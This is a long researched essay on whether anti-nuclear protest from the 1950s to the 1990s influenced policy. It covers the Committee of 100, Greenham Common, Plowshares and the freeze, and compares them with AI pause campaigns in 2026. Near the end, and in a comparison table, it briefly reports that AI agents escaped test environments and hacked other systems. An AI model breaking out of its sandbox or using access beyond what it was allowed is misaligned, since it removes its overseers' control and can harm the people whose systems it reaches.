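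Labour's conference abandoned unilateral disarmament in October 1961, about two weeks after the Trafalgar Square arrests. The vote is weak evidence of a backlash against the arrests, because several large unions had already changed sides at their own conferences that spring and summer, and the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had spent a year campaigning for the reversal. CND's lawful Easter marches also drew very large crowds in 1961 and 1962. Polls cannot separate the effect of the sit-downs from that of the Berlin crisis, which also frightened people in 1961.

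The sociologist Martin Shaw argues that the Committee of 100 was the driving force of the British movement from 1961 to 1963. The committee attracted attention, but there is little sign that the government's dislike of Russell made it more willing to listen to Collins. The quarrel between the two men also used up time and goodwill inside the movement.

### Greenham Common

In September 1981 a few dozen people, mostly women, walked from Cardiff to the air base at Greenham Common in Berkshire, where NATO planned to station cruise missiles. When the government ignored their request for a televised debate, some of them stayed and set up a camp, which soon became women-only and lasted until 2000.

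The women combined mass demonstrations with trespass. About 30,000 of them joined hands around the base in December 1982. On New Year's Day, 44 climbed the fence and danced on the unfinished missile bunkers, and 36 of them went to prison. In October 1983 women pulled down long stretches of fence, and police made 187 arrests.

Television and newspapers around the world showed these scenes. Much of the British popular press attacked the women as dirty, as bad mothers or as lesbians. The defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, told Parliament that November that soldiers might shoot intruders who got close to the missiles. The missiles arrived two weeks later, on schedule.

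Tabloid hostility to the Greenham women did not obviously spread to their cause. A few months after they surrounded the base, the British public was still more likely to see the American missiles as a danger than as a protection. CND's national membership grew from about 20,000 in 1981 to about 100,000 in 1984. Some CND members objected to the camp's exclusion of men, but CND still worked with it and, in April 1983, organised a 14-mile human chain linking Greenham to two weapons factories.

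This growth is weak evidence for a positive flank effect, because CND had been growing quickly before the camp began and the missiles themselves were the most likely reason. Nor did the government reward CND for being more moderate than the camp. In 1983 Heseltine set up a special unit to argue against unilateral disarmament. He also publicised the left-wing and communist links of CND's officers, which let him portray CND as extreme without relying on the women at Greenham.

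### Plowshares and the freeze

American Catholic radicals went further than the British. In September 1980 eight of them, including the priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. They hammered on two nose cones for nuclear warheads, poured blood on documents and waited for the police. They called themselves the Plowshares Eight, after the biblical verse about beating swords into ploughshares. Some received sentences of up to ten years, but after long appeals a judge resentenced them in 1990 to time served. In 1984 another group used a jackhammer on a missile silo in Missouri, and some of its members received 18-year sentences.

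These break-ins produced trials, some press coverage and a film, but no visible change in nuclear policy. Most involved only a handful of people, so national polls cannot measure their effect on public opinion. The freeze campaign kept away from the break-ins because it wanted the support of middle America.

The historian Bradford Martin argues that the freeze movement was easier to co-opt because it had no militant wing. Once Reagan had adopted the language of disarmament, he argues, most supporters could stop campaigning, satisfied, and there were no militants left to continue disruptive protests.

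On 14 June 1982, two days after the Central Park march, police arrested more than 1,600 people who were blocking the United Nations missions of five nuclear powers. Hundreds more went to jail for blockading the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. But these protesters had few ties to the freeze campaign, and the huge lawful march overshadowed them.

Western Europe gives a better test because its movements used civil disobedience much more. Its governments were at least as quick to borrow their opponents' language, so having a militant wing evidently did not protect the movements from co-optation. The zero option resembled the slogans on protesters' banners, and it helped NATO deploy the missiles that the women at Greenham were trying to stop.

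The opposite view is that the freeze campaign won over Congress by being respectable. Bishops, former officials and state legislatures had endorsed the freeze, so a representative could vote for it without seeming to side with lawbreakers. White House officials apparently saw this respectability as a threat, since they looked for Soviet agents behind the freeze and considered ways to divide the bishops. They would surely have welcomed the sight of a prominent freeze leader damaging weapons with a hammer. Their efforts show only what they thought would hurt the campaign, and they could have been wrong, but they knew Congress well.

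The freeze movement's respectable approach achieved less than it seemed to, because the resolution the House passed committed nobody to much. Equally respectable lobbying over the MX missile achieved more. Reagan could easily co-opt the freeze, mainly because many of its supporters simply wanted the arms race to stop, and he could tell them that he wanted reductions, which sounded even better. A militant wing would not have made that answer less appealing.

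The strongest American case for saying civil disobedience helped is the campaign against nuclear testing. After the 1984 election, some freeze activists who wanted direct action formed American Peace Test. According to government records, there were 536 demonstrations and 15,740 arrests at the Nevada Test Site between 1986 and 1994. Congress suspended testing in 1992, but lobbyists and sympathetic members were also asking for a suspension by lawful means. The Cold War had ended by then and Moscow had stopped testing, so Congress had good reasons to act even without the arrests.

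### What experiments have found

Unlike historians, experimenters can vary the radicals' behaviour while holding everything else constant. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about one activist group, whose tactics and aims varied at random, and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same.

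In the climate experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The animal rights experiment used similar contrasts. The two experiments used different rating scales, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Average rating | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
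|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics helped the moderates slightly in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Radical aims did not have the same effect. Moderates were no more popular alongside a group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year than alongside one that allowed 15 years. If this holds for nuclear weapons, demanding immediate disarmament did little by itself to make the freeze look sensible.

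Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and the contrast was fresh. Participants also did not hear a politician like Heseltine or a hostile tabloid say that the groups were all the same.

In other experiments, radicals mostly damaged their own image, but their effect on moderates varied. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that a violent flank raised support for moderates in one experiment, while in the other it only lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockading and defacing property hurt the activists' image but did no detectable harm to the wider climate movement. But Stanford Graduate School of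 Business reports six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. People may judge a cause by its radicals when they have no moderate group to compare them with, which could explain the difference.

The closest parallel to the Committee of 100 is a German experiment on road blockades. In *Worth the Risk*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 people a news report of a climate protest either in a park or blocking the street beside it. The blockade cut support for the action from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale. It did not change how people felt about Fridays for Future, a more moderate group, or how much they supported the protesters' demands. The sample leaned left and was two-thirds male, but the results looked similar in most of the subgroups the researchers checked. Participants had also seen so much coverage of real blockades that one more report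 may not have changed their views.

### What happened around real protests

Evidence from actual events is thinner. In 2024, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published a panel study of Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted traffic, museums and sporting events to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. According to Energy Monitor, greater awareness of the group after a disruptive campaign was associated with more support for the moderate Friends of the Earth in nationally representative YouGov surveys. The study had no comparison group that had missed the campaign, so other news at the time could have contributed to the result.

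Berglund, Davis and Finnerty write in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent". Using newspaper archives and polls, they found that only 16 percent of the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, yet concern about climate change barely changed. In a small, unrepresentative survey, 83 percent of people had heard of the group, but only 17 out of 250 could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

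The group's clearest success was setting the agenda. The number of articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after coverage of the protests increased. Labour later came to power and banned new licences, but Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether it would have taken a different position without the protests. The previous government had used the group to justify stricter protest laws that apply to everyone. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, but they do not claim a victory for this one.

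Hostile coverage may matter as much as activists' tactics. In *Do Words Matter*, Testori (2026) found that media framing and tactics were both associated with people's opinions of climate activism, and that those opinions were associated with their willingness to bear a cost for climate action. The women at Greenham also faced hostile coverage that they could not control.

### From opinion to votes

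Nearly all of this evidence is about public opinion, but nuclear decisions depended more on presidents, allies and legislators. McAdam and Su's *The War at Home* (2002) comes closer to measuring decisions. It compares New York Times reports of protests against the Vietnam War with votes on the war in Congress from 1965 to 1973.

They found that when demonstrators used violence or damaged property, Congress tended to vote on the war less often but more in favour of peace. When demonstrations were large, it tended to vote more often but with fewer results that favoured peace.

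The combined effect is therefore hard to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress would hold ten votes after peaceful protest, four of which favour peace, and six after violent protest, three of which favour peace. The share would rise from 40 to 50 percent, but the peace movement would win one vote fewer. The study also cannot easily rule out that a stalled Congress drove some protesters to violence.

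The Vietnam results should transfer best to weapons that Congress had to fund, such as the MX. They apply much less to the Euromissiles, which depended on European parliaments and on Moscow. The Vietnam War also killed tens of thousands of Americans and threatened young men with the draft, which put pressure on legislators that no nuclear protest could create. Findings about violent demonstrations are a poor guide to Greenham or the Committee of 100, whose members mostly held nonviolent sit-down protests.

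The finding about large demonstrations resembles what happened to the freeze. The freeze reached a House vote soon after the June 1982 march but did not stop the House from funding the MX.

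## Why did the movements shrink after partial victories?

Mass protest against nuclear weapons shrank after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and again after the huge marches of 1982 and 1983. Only the first decline clearly followed a victory. The second began after West European parliaments had accepted the new missiles. By then Reagan had softened his rhetoric but had given the freeze campaign little else.

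### How far protest fell

At Easter 1964 CND held a parade and rally in London instead of its usual march from Aldermaston. The Press' *C.N.D. Rally in London* (1964) describes thousands cheering a Russian archbishop who called the test ban treaty "a first swallow heralding the summer". But the decline started at different times in different places. Easter marches drew an estimated 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 and about half a million in 20 countries in 1964.

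In the United States, attention shifted quickly from nuclear weapons to Vietnam. In July 1966, according to Boyer, SANE's board listed disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb together as item 9 on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam. In 1969 the organisation dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. When a Gallup poll that year asked Americans to name the country's two or three most important problems, 63 percent of answers mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

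The date of the second decline depends on what one counts. In Giugni's count, American peace protests peaked in 1982 and then fell as quickly as they had risen. Later in the decade, peace groups mostly protested about Central America and military spending, and rarely drew large numbers. But Cortright says membership growth at groups such as SANE peaked in 1986, and Wittner thinks the movement declined sharply only in the 1990s, after the Cold War. These accounts are compatible because people can remain members of a group for years after they stop protesting.

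### Relief, exhaustion and other causes

Relief best explains why the first decline began. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed that Americans had lost their acute concern about nuclear war. He attributed this to the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the treaty, and signs of better relations with Moscow. The major American escalation in Vietnam came only in February 1965, so the war cannot have started the decline.

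The Vietnam War explains why the movement stayed small. The war was killing people every day, while nuclear war was only a possibility. It also split SANE, because some leaders, including the paediatrician Benjamin Spock, wanted to work with the most radical opponents of the war. Norman Cousins resigned in 1967 after a bitter dispute over this. SANE had already lost most of its young supporters in 1960. After a senator accused it of harbouring communists, it barred them from membership, and its student branch broke away. Many of the students who led the protests of the later 1960s therefore had little connection with the older campaign.

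The treaty also left the movement without a simple demand. "Stop the tests" had united pacifists, who wanted no bombs at all, with parents worried about strontium-90 in milk. After 1963 the parents had most of what they wanted. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank pointed out in 1967 that nobody could see, feel, taste or smell a missile in its silo.

Exhaustion must have contributed to both declines, as Wittner says of the first, but its effect is hard to test. Every long campaign tires some of its members, and some campaigns keep growing anyway because new people join.

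Defeat explains more of the decline in Europe in the 1980s. Once the missiles had arrived, a parliamentary vote could no longer easily meet the demand for "No cruise, no Pershing". In the Netherlands, where the government put off its decision on deployment, opponents were still collecting millions of signatures in 1985. One country is thin evidence, but it suggests that people protest for longer while the decision is still open.

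### Why a response makes protest harder

Meyer argues that a movement shrinks when political institutions appear able to manage the problem it has raised, even if they have not solved it. He does not consider fatigue the main reason for these declines. Large movements are coalitions built around short, simple demands. When a government opens talks, softens its language or signs a limited treaty, it satisfies only some members of the coalition, and the demand that united them seems less urgent. Organisers then have to ask people to march for something more complicated, which takes as much time and money as before.

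He also sees a cycle in which a government departs from its usual policy and shuts out its critics, protest grows, the government returns to something like the old policy, and protest shrinks. The early 1980s fit this cycle well, since Reagan's officials first rejected arms control and then took it up again.

American opinion in 1984 also supports Meyer's argument. About 70 percent of the public still favoured a freeze that year, so Reagan had not persuaded people that it was a bad idea. Many supporters had evidently stopped thinking they needed to act.

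But some concessions did not quiet protest. The moratorium of 1958 stopped all American, British and Soviet tests, which was more than the 1963 treaty did, yet the movements kept growing. The zero option did not stop the European protests either. This may be because the moratorium could end at any time, as it did in 1961, and the zero option left NATO's deployment date in place, while the treaty looked permanent. If this is right, a concession reduces protest mainly when people believe it will last.

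### Nuclear tests after 1963

The harm from the first decline can be seen in the number of tests. The figures below come from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, which lists tests by country and type. The few underwater tests are in the second column. France and China never signed the treaty.

| Year | US, Soviet and British tests above ground | US, Soviet and British tests underground | French and Chinese tests | Total |
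|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 | 1 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 3 | 50 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 | 5 | 58 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 | 10 | 76 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 | 5 | 64 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 | 6 | 79 |

Meyer says that the number of tests rose after the treaty, but this depends on the years compared. There were 302 tests in 1959–63 and 337 in 1964–68. However, the moratorium covered more than half of the earlier period. If the earlier period is 1958–62 instead, it has 368 tests, and the total fell slightly.

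Between 1958–62 and 1964–68, American tests rose from 183 to 229 while Soviet tests fell from 172 to 75. The clearest change was the rise in underground tests by the three governments that had signed the treaty, from 86 to 307. Some of these explosions were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

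Meyer goes further and argues that arms control protected the arms race from its opponents. He takes the idea from the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal, who complained in 1976 that the SALT talks had "institutionalized" the competition. Leaders could tell worried citizens that they shared the same aim and were negotiating to reach it, while continuing to build more accurate missiles with more warheads.

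This is a fair description of the years after 1963, but it does not show that the movement would have achieved more without the treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on a ban that included underground tests, and Vietnam would have drawn activists away anyway. The treaty also spared people much fallout. Arms control agreements sometimes helped later campaigners too, who could accuse Reagan of planning to break the ABM Treaty.

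### Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete

The accusation concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan announced in a speech on 23 March 1983. The House of Representatives had begun debating the freeze a week earlier, and a vote on the MX missile was due in May. Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and spoke of freeing the world from the threat of nuclear war. Two weeks before the speech, he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire.

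Santese thinks the speech was probably part of the White House effort to win over people who were worried about nuclear war. The wording fits the advice of the group working against the freeze, which wanted Reagan to show that he shared the public's fears. But this is an inference from the timing and language. Reagan may simply have believed in the idea, and the speech surprised some of his advisers, which would be odd if it had come from an organised publicity campaign.

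Whatever the motive, the plan put activists in an awkward position. They had been saying that nuclear weapons threatened everyone, and Reagan now agreed and offered a defence against them. To oppose him, they had to explain why a defence could be dangerous. That argument involved treaties, Soviet countermeasures and an arms race in space, and was much harder to reduce to a slogan than "freeze".

Activists also had nothing to blockade, because the missile shield was only a research project. The Freeze Campaign added warnings about the shield to its fact sheets but organised no public events about it, and spent the rest of 1983 on the freeze and the Euromissiles. Scientists and politicians took over most of the argument about missile defence. The plan therefore divided the movement's work between experts and marchers, though there is little sign that many activists came to support it.

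The effect of Reagan's missile defence plan on the public is uncertain. The House passed the freeze resolution by a wide margin six weeks after the speech announcing the plan, and the European protests had not yet peaked. The debate did shift over time. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and then asked about missile defence instead. Santese concludes that the plan, along with Reagan's softer tone towards Moscow, weakened the movement "at least moderately". The two happened together, so their effects are hard to separate.

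### From the streets to Congress

Cortright argues that shrinking marches do not mean a movement has collapsed. He is responding to the social movement scholars Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas, who argued that American opposition to the Iraq War collapsed after Obama's election in 2008. Cortright says people march when officials will not listen, and turn to lobbying and elections when they see a chance of winning there. He accepts that street protest shrinks, but says this is partly because members are busy with that other work.

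The American campaign against nuclear tests is his best example. After the House passed its vague freeze resolution in 1983, some activists wanted to put at least one part of the freeze into effect. They chose a halt to testing because they thought governments could not develop new weapons without tests. They called this the "quick freeze".

Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing in August 1985 gave SANE and the Freeze Campaign an opportunity to press both superpowers to stop, and they collected more than a million signatures in three months. In November, a delegation gave the petition to Gorbachev at the Geneva summit. He had already stopped testing, so the petition could do little more than encourage him to continue, and persuading the US government to stop was harder.

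In 1986 Representative Edward Markey proposed ending funding for American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained from such tests and allowed verification. The House approved the proposal in August, 234 to 155. That year it also voted to limit tests of anti-satellite weapons and to cut Reagan's requests for missile defence and the military budget. A reporter for Congressional Quarterly called the votes an arms control "grand slam". But not all of these measures became law. Senators Hatfield and Kennedy could not get a majority for a test ban in the Senate. The House voted for a ban again in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate refused to follow.

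Cortright is right that the movement was still active, and membership figures support him. His account also shows why marches still mattered. As in the MX fight, the lobbyists depended on supporters in legislators' districts, many of whom had presumably joined during the protests of the early 1980s. A lobby can rely on such supporters for some years, but eventually it needs new ones.

### The law of 1992

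Activists in Oregon helped find the eventual sponsor of the law that stopped American nuclear testing. Oregon Peaceworks persuaded Mike Kopetski, a state legislator, to run for Congress, and asked him to join the protests at the Nevada Test Site, which he did. He narrowly lost the 1988 election, then won in 1990 with help from peace and environmental groups. In the autumn of 1991 he introduced a bill for a twelve-month halt to testing, modelled on the earlier House measures.

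The bill passed the House easily. In the Senate, Hatfield and the Democratic leader, George Mitchell, won over James Exon, a hawkish Democrat from Nebraska, with a revised version. The revision shortened the halt to nine months, but also required an end to American tests after 1996 and talks on a full test ban. The Senate passed it 68 to 26.

President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that contained $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. He signed the bill on 2 October 1992. The last American test had taken place nine days earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

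### How much credit do activists deserve?

The end of the Cold War was probably the main reason the Senate changed its mind. Activists failed in 1986 despite having a bill, a House majority and a large membership. By 1992 the membership was probably smaller, but the Soviet Union had held its last test in October 1990 and had then dissolved. Senators no longer had to worry that a rival superpower would get ahead.

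Protest also played some part in the Soviet decision. Wittner describes a mass movement called Nevada-Semipalatinsk, named after the American and Soviet test sites, that was inspired by the demonstrations in Nevada and forced the Soviet government to close its sites. But that government was losing control of much else at the time, so it is hard to know how much the movement would have achieved against a stronger government.

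The Soviet collapse was not enough to stop American tests, though. The United States had cut back from 18 tests in 1984 to 7 in 1991, but it might have continued at a low rate for years, and in 1991 the Bush administration announced a programme of further tests. Congress used its control of funding to end the programme, and it had a bill ready because activists and their allies had been promoting one since 1986. Those activists and allies deserve a good deal of credit for when American testing stopped, and for the number falling to zero instead of five or six a year.

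Much of this account comes from people who took part. Cortright was among those arrested in Nevada, and he bases Kopetski's story on interviews with organisers, who may overrate their importance to the victory. But the votes and dates are on record, and the law did what the campaign had asked for, which is rare in this history.

Activists also had to defend the result. By Wittner's account, President Clinton began to back away from a comprehensive ban in 1993, and disarmament groups and members of Congress campaigned until he extended the moratorium that July. Formal negotiations began in 1994, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said at the ceremony that "ordinary people everywhere" had sought it. Campaigners had indeed wanted a comprehensive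 ban in the 1950s and had failed to get one in 1963.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not come into force because it lacks required ratifications from nine countries, including the United States. In 1992, 68 senators had voted for a moratorium on nuclear testing, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The movement had shrunk in the meantime, but Republicans had also taken control of the Senate, and Clinton could not attach the treaty to a spending bill with money for Texas, as the moratorium's supporters had done.

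## Do AI pause campaigns have the conditions that gave anti-nuclear protest influence?

In the autumn of 2026 American campaigners revived the word "freeze" to demand that companies stop building more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). As with the nuclear freeze campaign in 1982, public sympathy is wide and experts disagree in public. But the AI campaigners' crowds are far smaller, private companies pay for the technology, and no rival government has offered to stop.

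### Who wants a pause, and what they mean by it

Irreplaceable, an organisation launched in August 2026, runs the American campaign, Freeze AI Now. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. Its campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including the consumer group Public Citizen, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. They want AI development to stop while the public and Congress set rules. Their concerns range from lost jobs and surveillance to the possibility that AI will kill everyone.

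The same page cites the nuclear precedent. According to the page, a million people filled Central Park in June 1982, and Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". This omits the next five years, when the Senate rejected the freeze, NATO deployed its missiles and Reagan won 49 states. The page also describes people as having "walked out" in 1982, but the Central Park march was on a Saturday.

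PauseAI is older and has a narrower aim. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* says PauseAI demands a halt to developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, until effective regulation is in place. Before a march in London in February 2026, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* asked the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle by promising to stop if every other company and country stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked them. This is very close to Randall Forsberg's 1980 proposal and has the same advantage of not asking anyone to stop alone.

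Pull the Plug helped organise that march and shared its demand, but it asked for something broader at its own march in December. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for democratic oversight and regulation, without mentioning a pause, and complains about misinformation, stolen copyright and damage to the environment.

On 12 November, American nonprofits including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), its rival Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want the court to block further work on the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger.

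Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told marchers in London that people with many different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* calls this mix of motives both a challenge and an opportunity. The campaign against nuclear testing had a similar mix, and many of the parents involved left when tests moved underground. A farmer who opposes a data centre might also leave the AI campaign once the company builds it somewhere else.

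### How many people turn up

| Date | Action | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, London | 2 |
| February 2025 | PauseAI, Parliament Square, London | About 20 |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others, London | More than 300 |
| 20 October 2026 | Freeze AI Now walkout, 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's San Francisco office; national total unknown |
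| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds |

The figures for the first two protests come from two articles in a local newspaper, Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) and Jones's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. The February 2026 figure is the organisers' own, from a press release in which PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest ever protest specifically about AI.

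The November figure of 1,000 is the least certain. It comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short article on a small AI news site that may be repeating what PauseAI told it. The December figure is firmer because Mills and Royle both report "hundreds". Royle's article, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), appeared in Socialist Worker, which supported the march and had no reason to understate its size.

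Even if 1,000 people came in November, the October 1983 London march against the Euromissiles was 200 to 400 times as large. The contrast is greater in Germany. More than a million West Germans marched in autumn 1983, while Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) describes a September 2026 rally in Berlin as one of the first of its kind in the country.

The protests' growth is more impressive than their size. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the group's work, describes a scenario in which protests double every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister has to open negotiations for a global pause. If the November figure is right, protests have grown faster than that, from 300 people to 1,000 in just under nine months, which means doubling about every five months.

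But a million people would still require about ten more doublings, which would take until early 2031 at the recent rate and until the autumn of 2032 at the scenario's rate. AI companies will have done a lot by then. A few small marches also give no good reason to expect steady doubling, just as nobody could have predicted CND's membership in 1990 from its growth in 1982.

A movement can grow suddenly, though. The march in Central Park came only nineteen months after the freeze votes in western Massachusetts. Small protests sometimes succeed too. In the late 1990s, European activists against genetically modified (GM) crops relied on small stunts, such as occupying a company's offices in superhero costumes, and European governments stopped approving new GM crops.

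### Popular, but how important to voters?

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to the pollster's summary (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

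Support for an actual pause is just as high. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Common Dreams reports that in a survey by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, 68 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it.

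People are less keen on stopping AI development altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most likely voters preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules. Yet *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These answers are compatible if people want to keep the AI they use but do not want a much more powerful kind. They also mean that a proposal to pause development will win more votes than a proposal to ban it.

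The nuclear freeze was about as popular, yet it did little for Mondale in 1984 because few voters gave it priority. The newest AI polls provide much less evidence about this kind of priority. In the Associated Press poll, people rated the importance of various AI policy goals, which does not show whether they care more about AI than about prices or health care. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll in which 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who would regulate AI, but voters with that preference may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

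In a survey from 2023 or earlier, fewer than 0.5 percent of Americans called AI the most important political issue. Equally few named Medicare, yet abolishing it would be politically dangerous, so a low share does not mean that politicians can safely ignore an issue. The share naming AI may well be higher now. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major races before the November 2026 elections, and Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Few people thought either party had an advantage on AI, so a candidate could still try to win votes with it.

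### The conditions compared

In Giugni's joint-effect model, protest matters only alongside political allies or favourable public opinion, so turnout alone may not show how much influence a campaign has. The table compares the conditions that helped anti-nuclear campaigns with the position of AI campaigns in December 2026.

| Condition | Anti-nuclear campaigns | AI campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | About 70% for a freeze; few voted on it | 64–68% for slowing or pausing; priority unclear |
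| Divided experts | Former senior officials backed the freeze | Researchers and heads of AI companies warn of disaster |
| Allies in legislatures | Leading senators from both parties | Sanders and some Democrats, few Republicans; more than 70 British parliamentarians |
| Visible incidents | Fallout with known victims; false alarms | AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems |
| A point where government can say no | Votes on money for missiles and tests | No budget vote; planning decisions, courts and proposed laws |
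| Allied governments | Had to accept missiles on their own soil | Some power over sales, little over development |
| A willing rival | Moscow halted tests in 1958 and 1985 | Talks with China, but no offer to halt |
| Limits that others can check | Seismometers, satellites, later inspectors | Data centres are visible, but their work is not |

AI pause campaigns most resemble the anti-nuclear movement in having public support and divided experts. The other conditions are weaker or missing, and the lack of a budget vote is probably the most serious problem in the United States.

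### Experts who take the argument outside

In Meyer's account of mass protest, experts who lose an argument with other experts take it to the public. The events of September 2026 fit that account very well. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies had to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then said that progress could go very badly in two ways, one of which was losing control of the future to AI.

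The nuclear freeze had no close equivalent to AI developers who warn about the technology while building it. William Colby had left the CIA years before he endorsed the freeze. A closer parallel would have been the directors of the American weapons laboratories asking for restraint in 1982 while they went on designing warheads. The AI warnings are harder to dismiss because the speakers have money at stake, but a sceptic can reply that a company that is ahead could benefit from a slowdown that binds its competitors.

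The warnings helped PauseAI recruit. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, and that Joseph Miller, who runs the British group, credited Coxon with making the message "click". Campaigners then protested outside Downing Street, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) put Hubinger's estimate in its headline. But signing up takes little effort, and only about 1,000 people came to the rally two months later.

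The other event that month was a series of news stories about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026). These incidents resemble the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 more than the Bravo test. They show that experts can lose control of a machine, but they have no victims comparable to the Japanese fishermen. The news about the agents and the resignation came so close together that nobody can separate their effects on recruitment.

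Neither seems to have changed many minds about a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67 percent in favour and 16 percent against in summer 2025. The Data for Progress survey found 68 percent in favour. It came out the day after Coxon resigned, so most or all of its interviews took place before his warning. The questions differ, but it looks as if most people who would support a pause already did. The same was true of the freeze when *The Day After* aired.

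### Where could a government say no?

Congress stopped half of the planned MX missiles, and later all nuclear tests, by refusing to fund them. Both programs needed Congress to approve their money, so inaction would also have stopped them. Private companies fund AI, however, and will continue if Congress does nothing. Campaigners therefore need a new law, which must pass both houses and then get either the signature of President Donald Trump, who opposes slowing down, or a two-thirds vote in each house.

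The best opportunities for refusal are local. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) early in the year, 49 percent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and 21 percent supported one. In Britain, 35 people travelled by coach from north Devon to join the December march because a company wants to build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. A farmer and local councillor among them told Socialist Worker that the centre would need billions of litres of water, but the company promises a closed system that would not drain local supplies.

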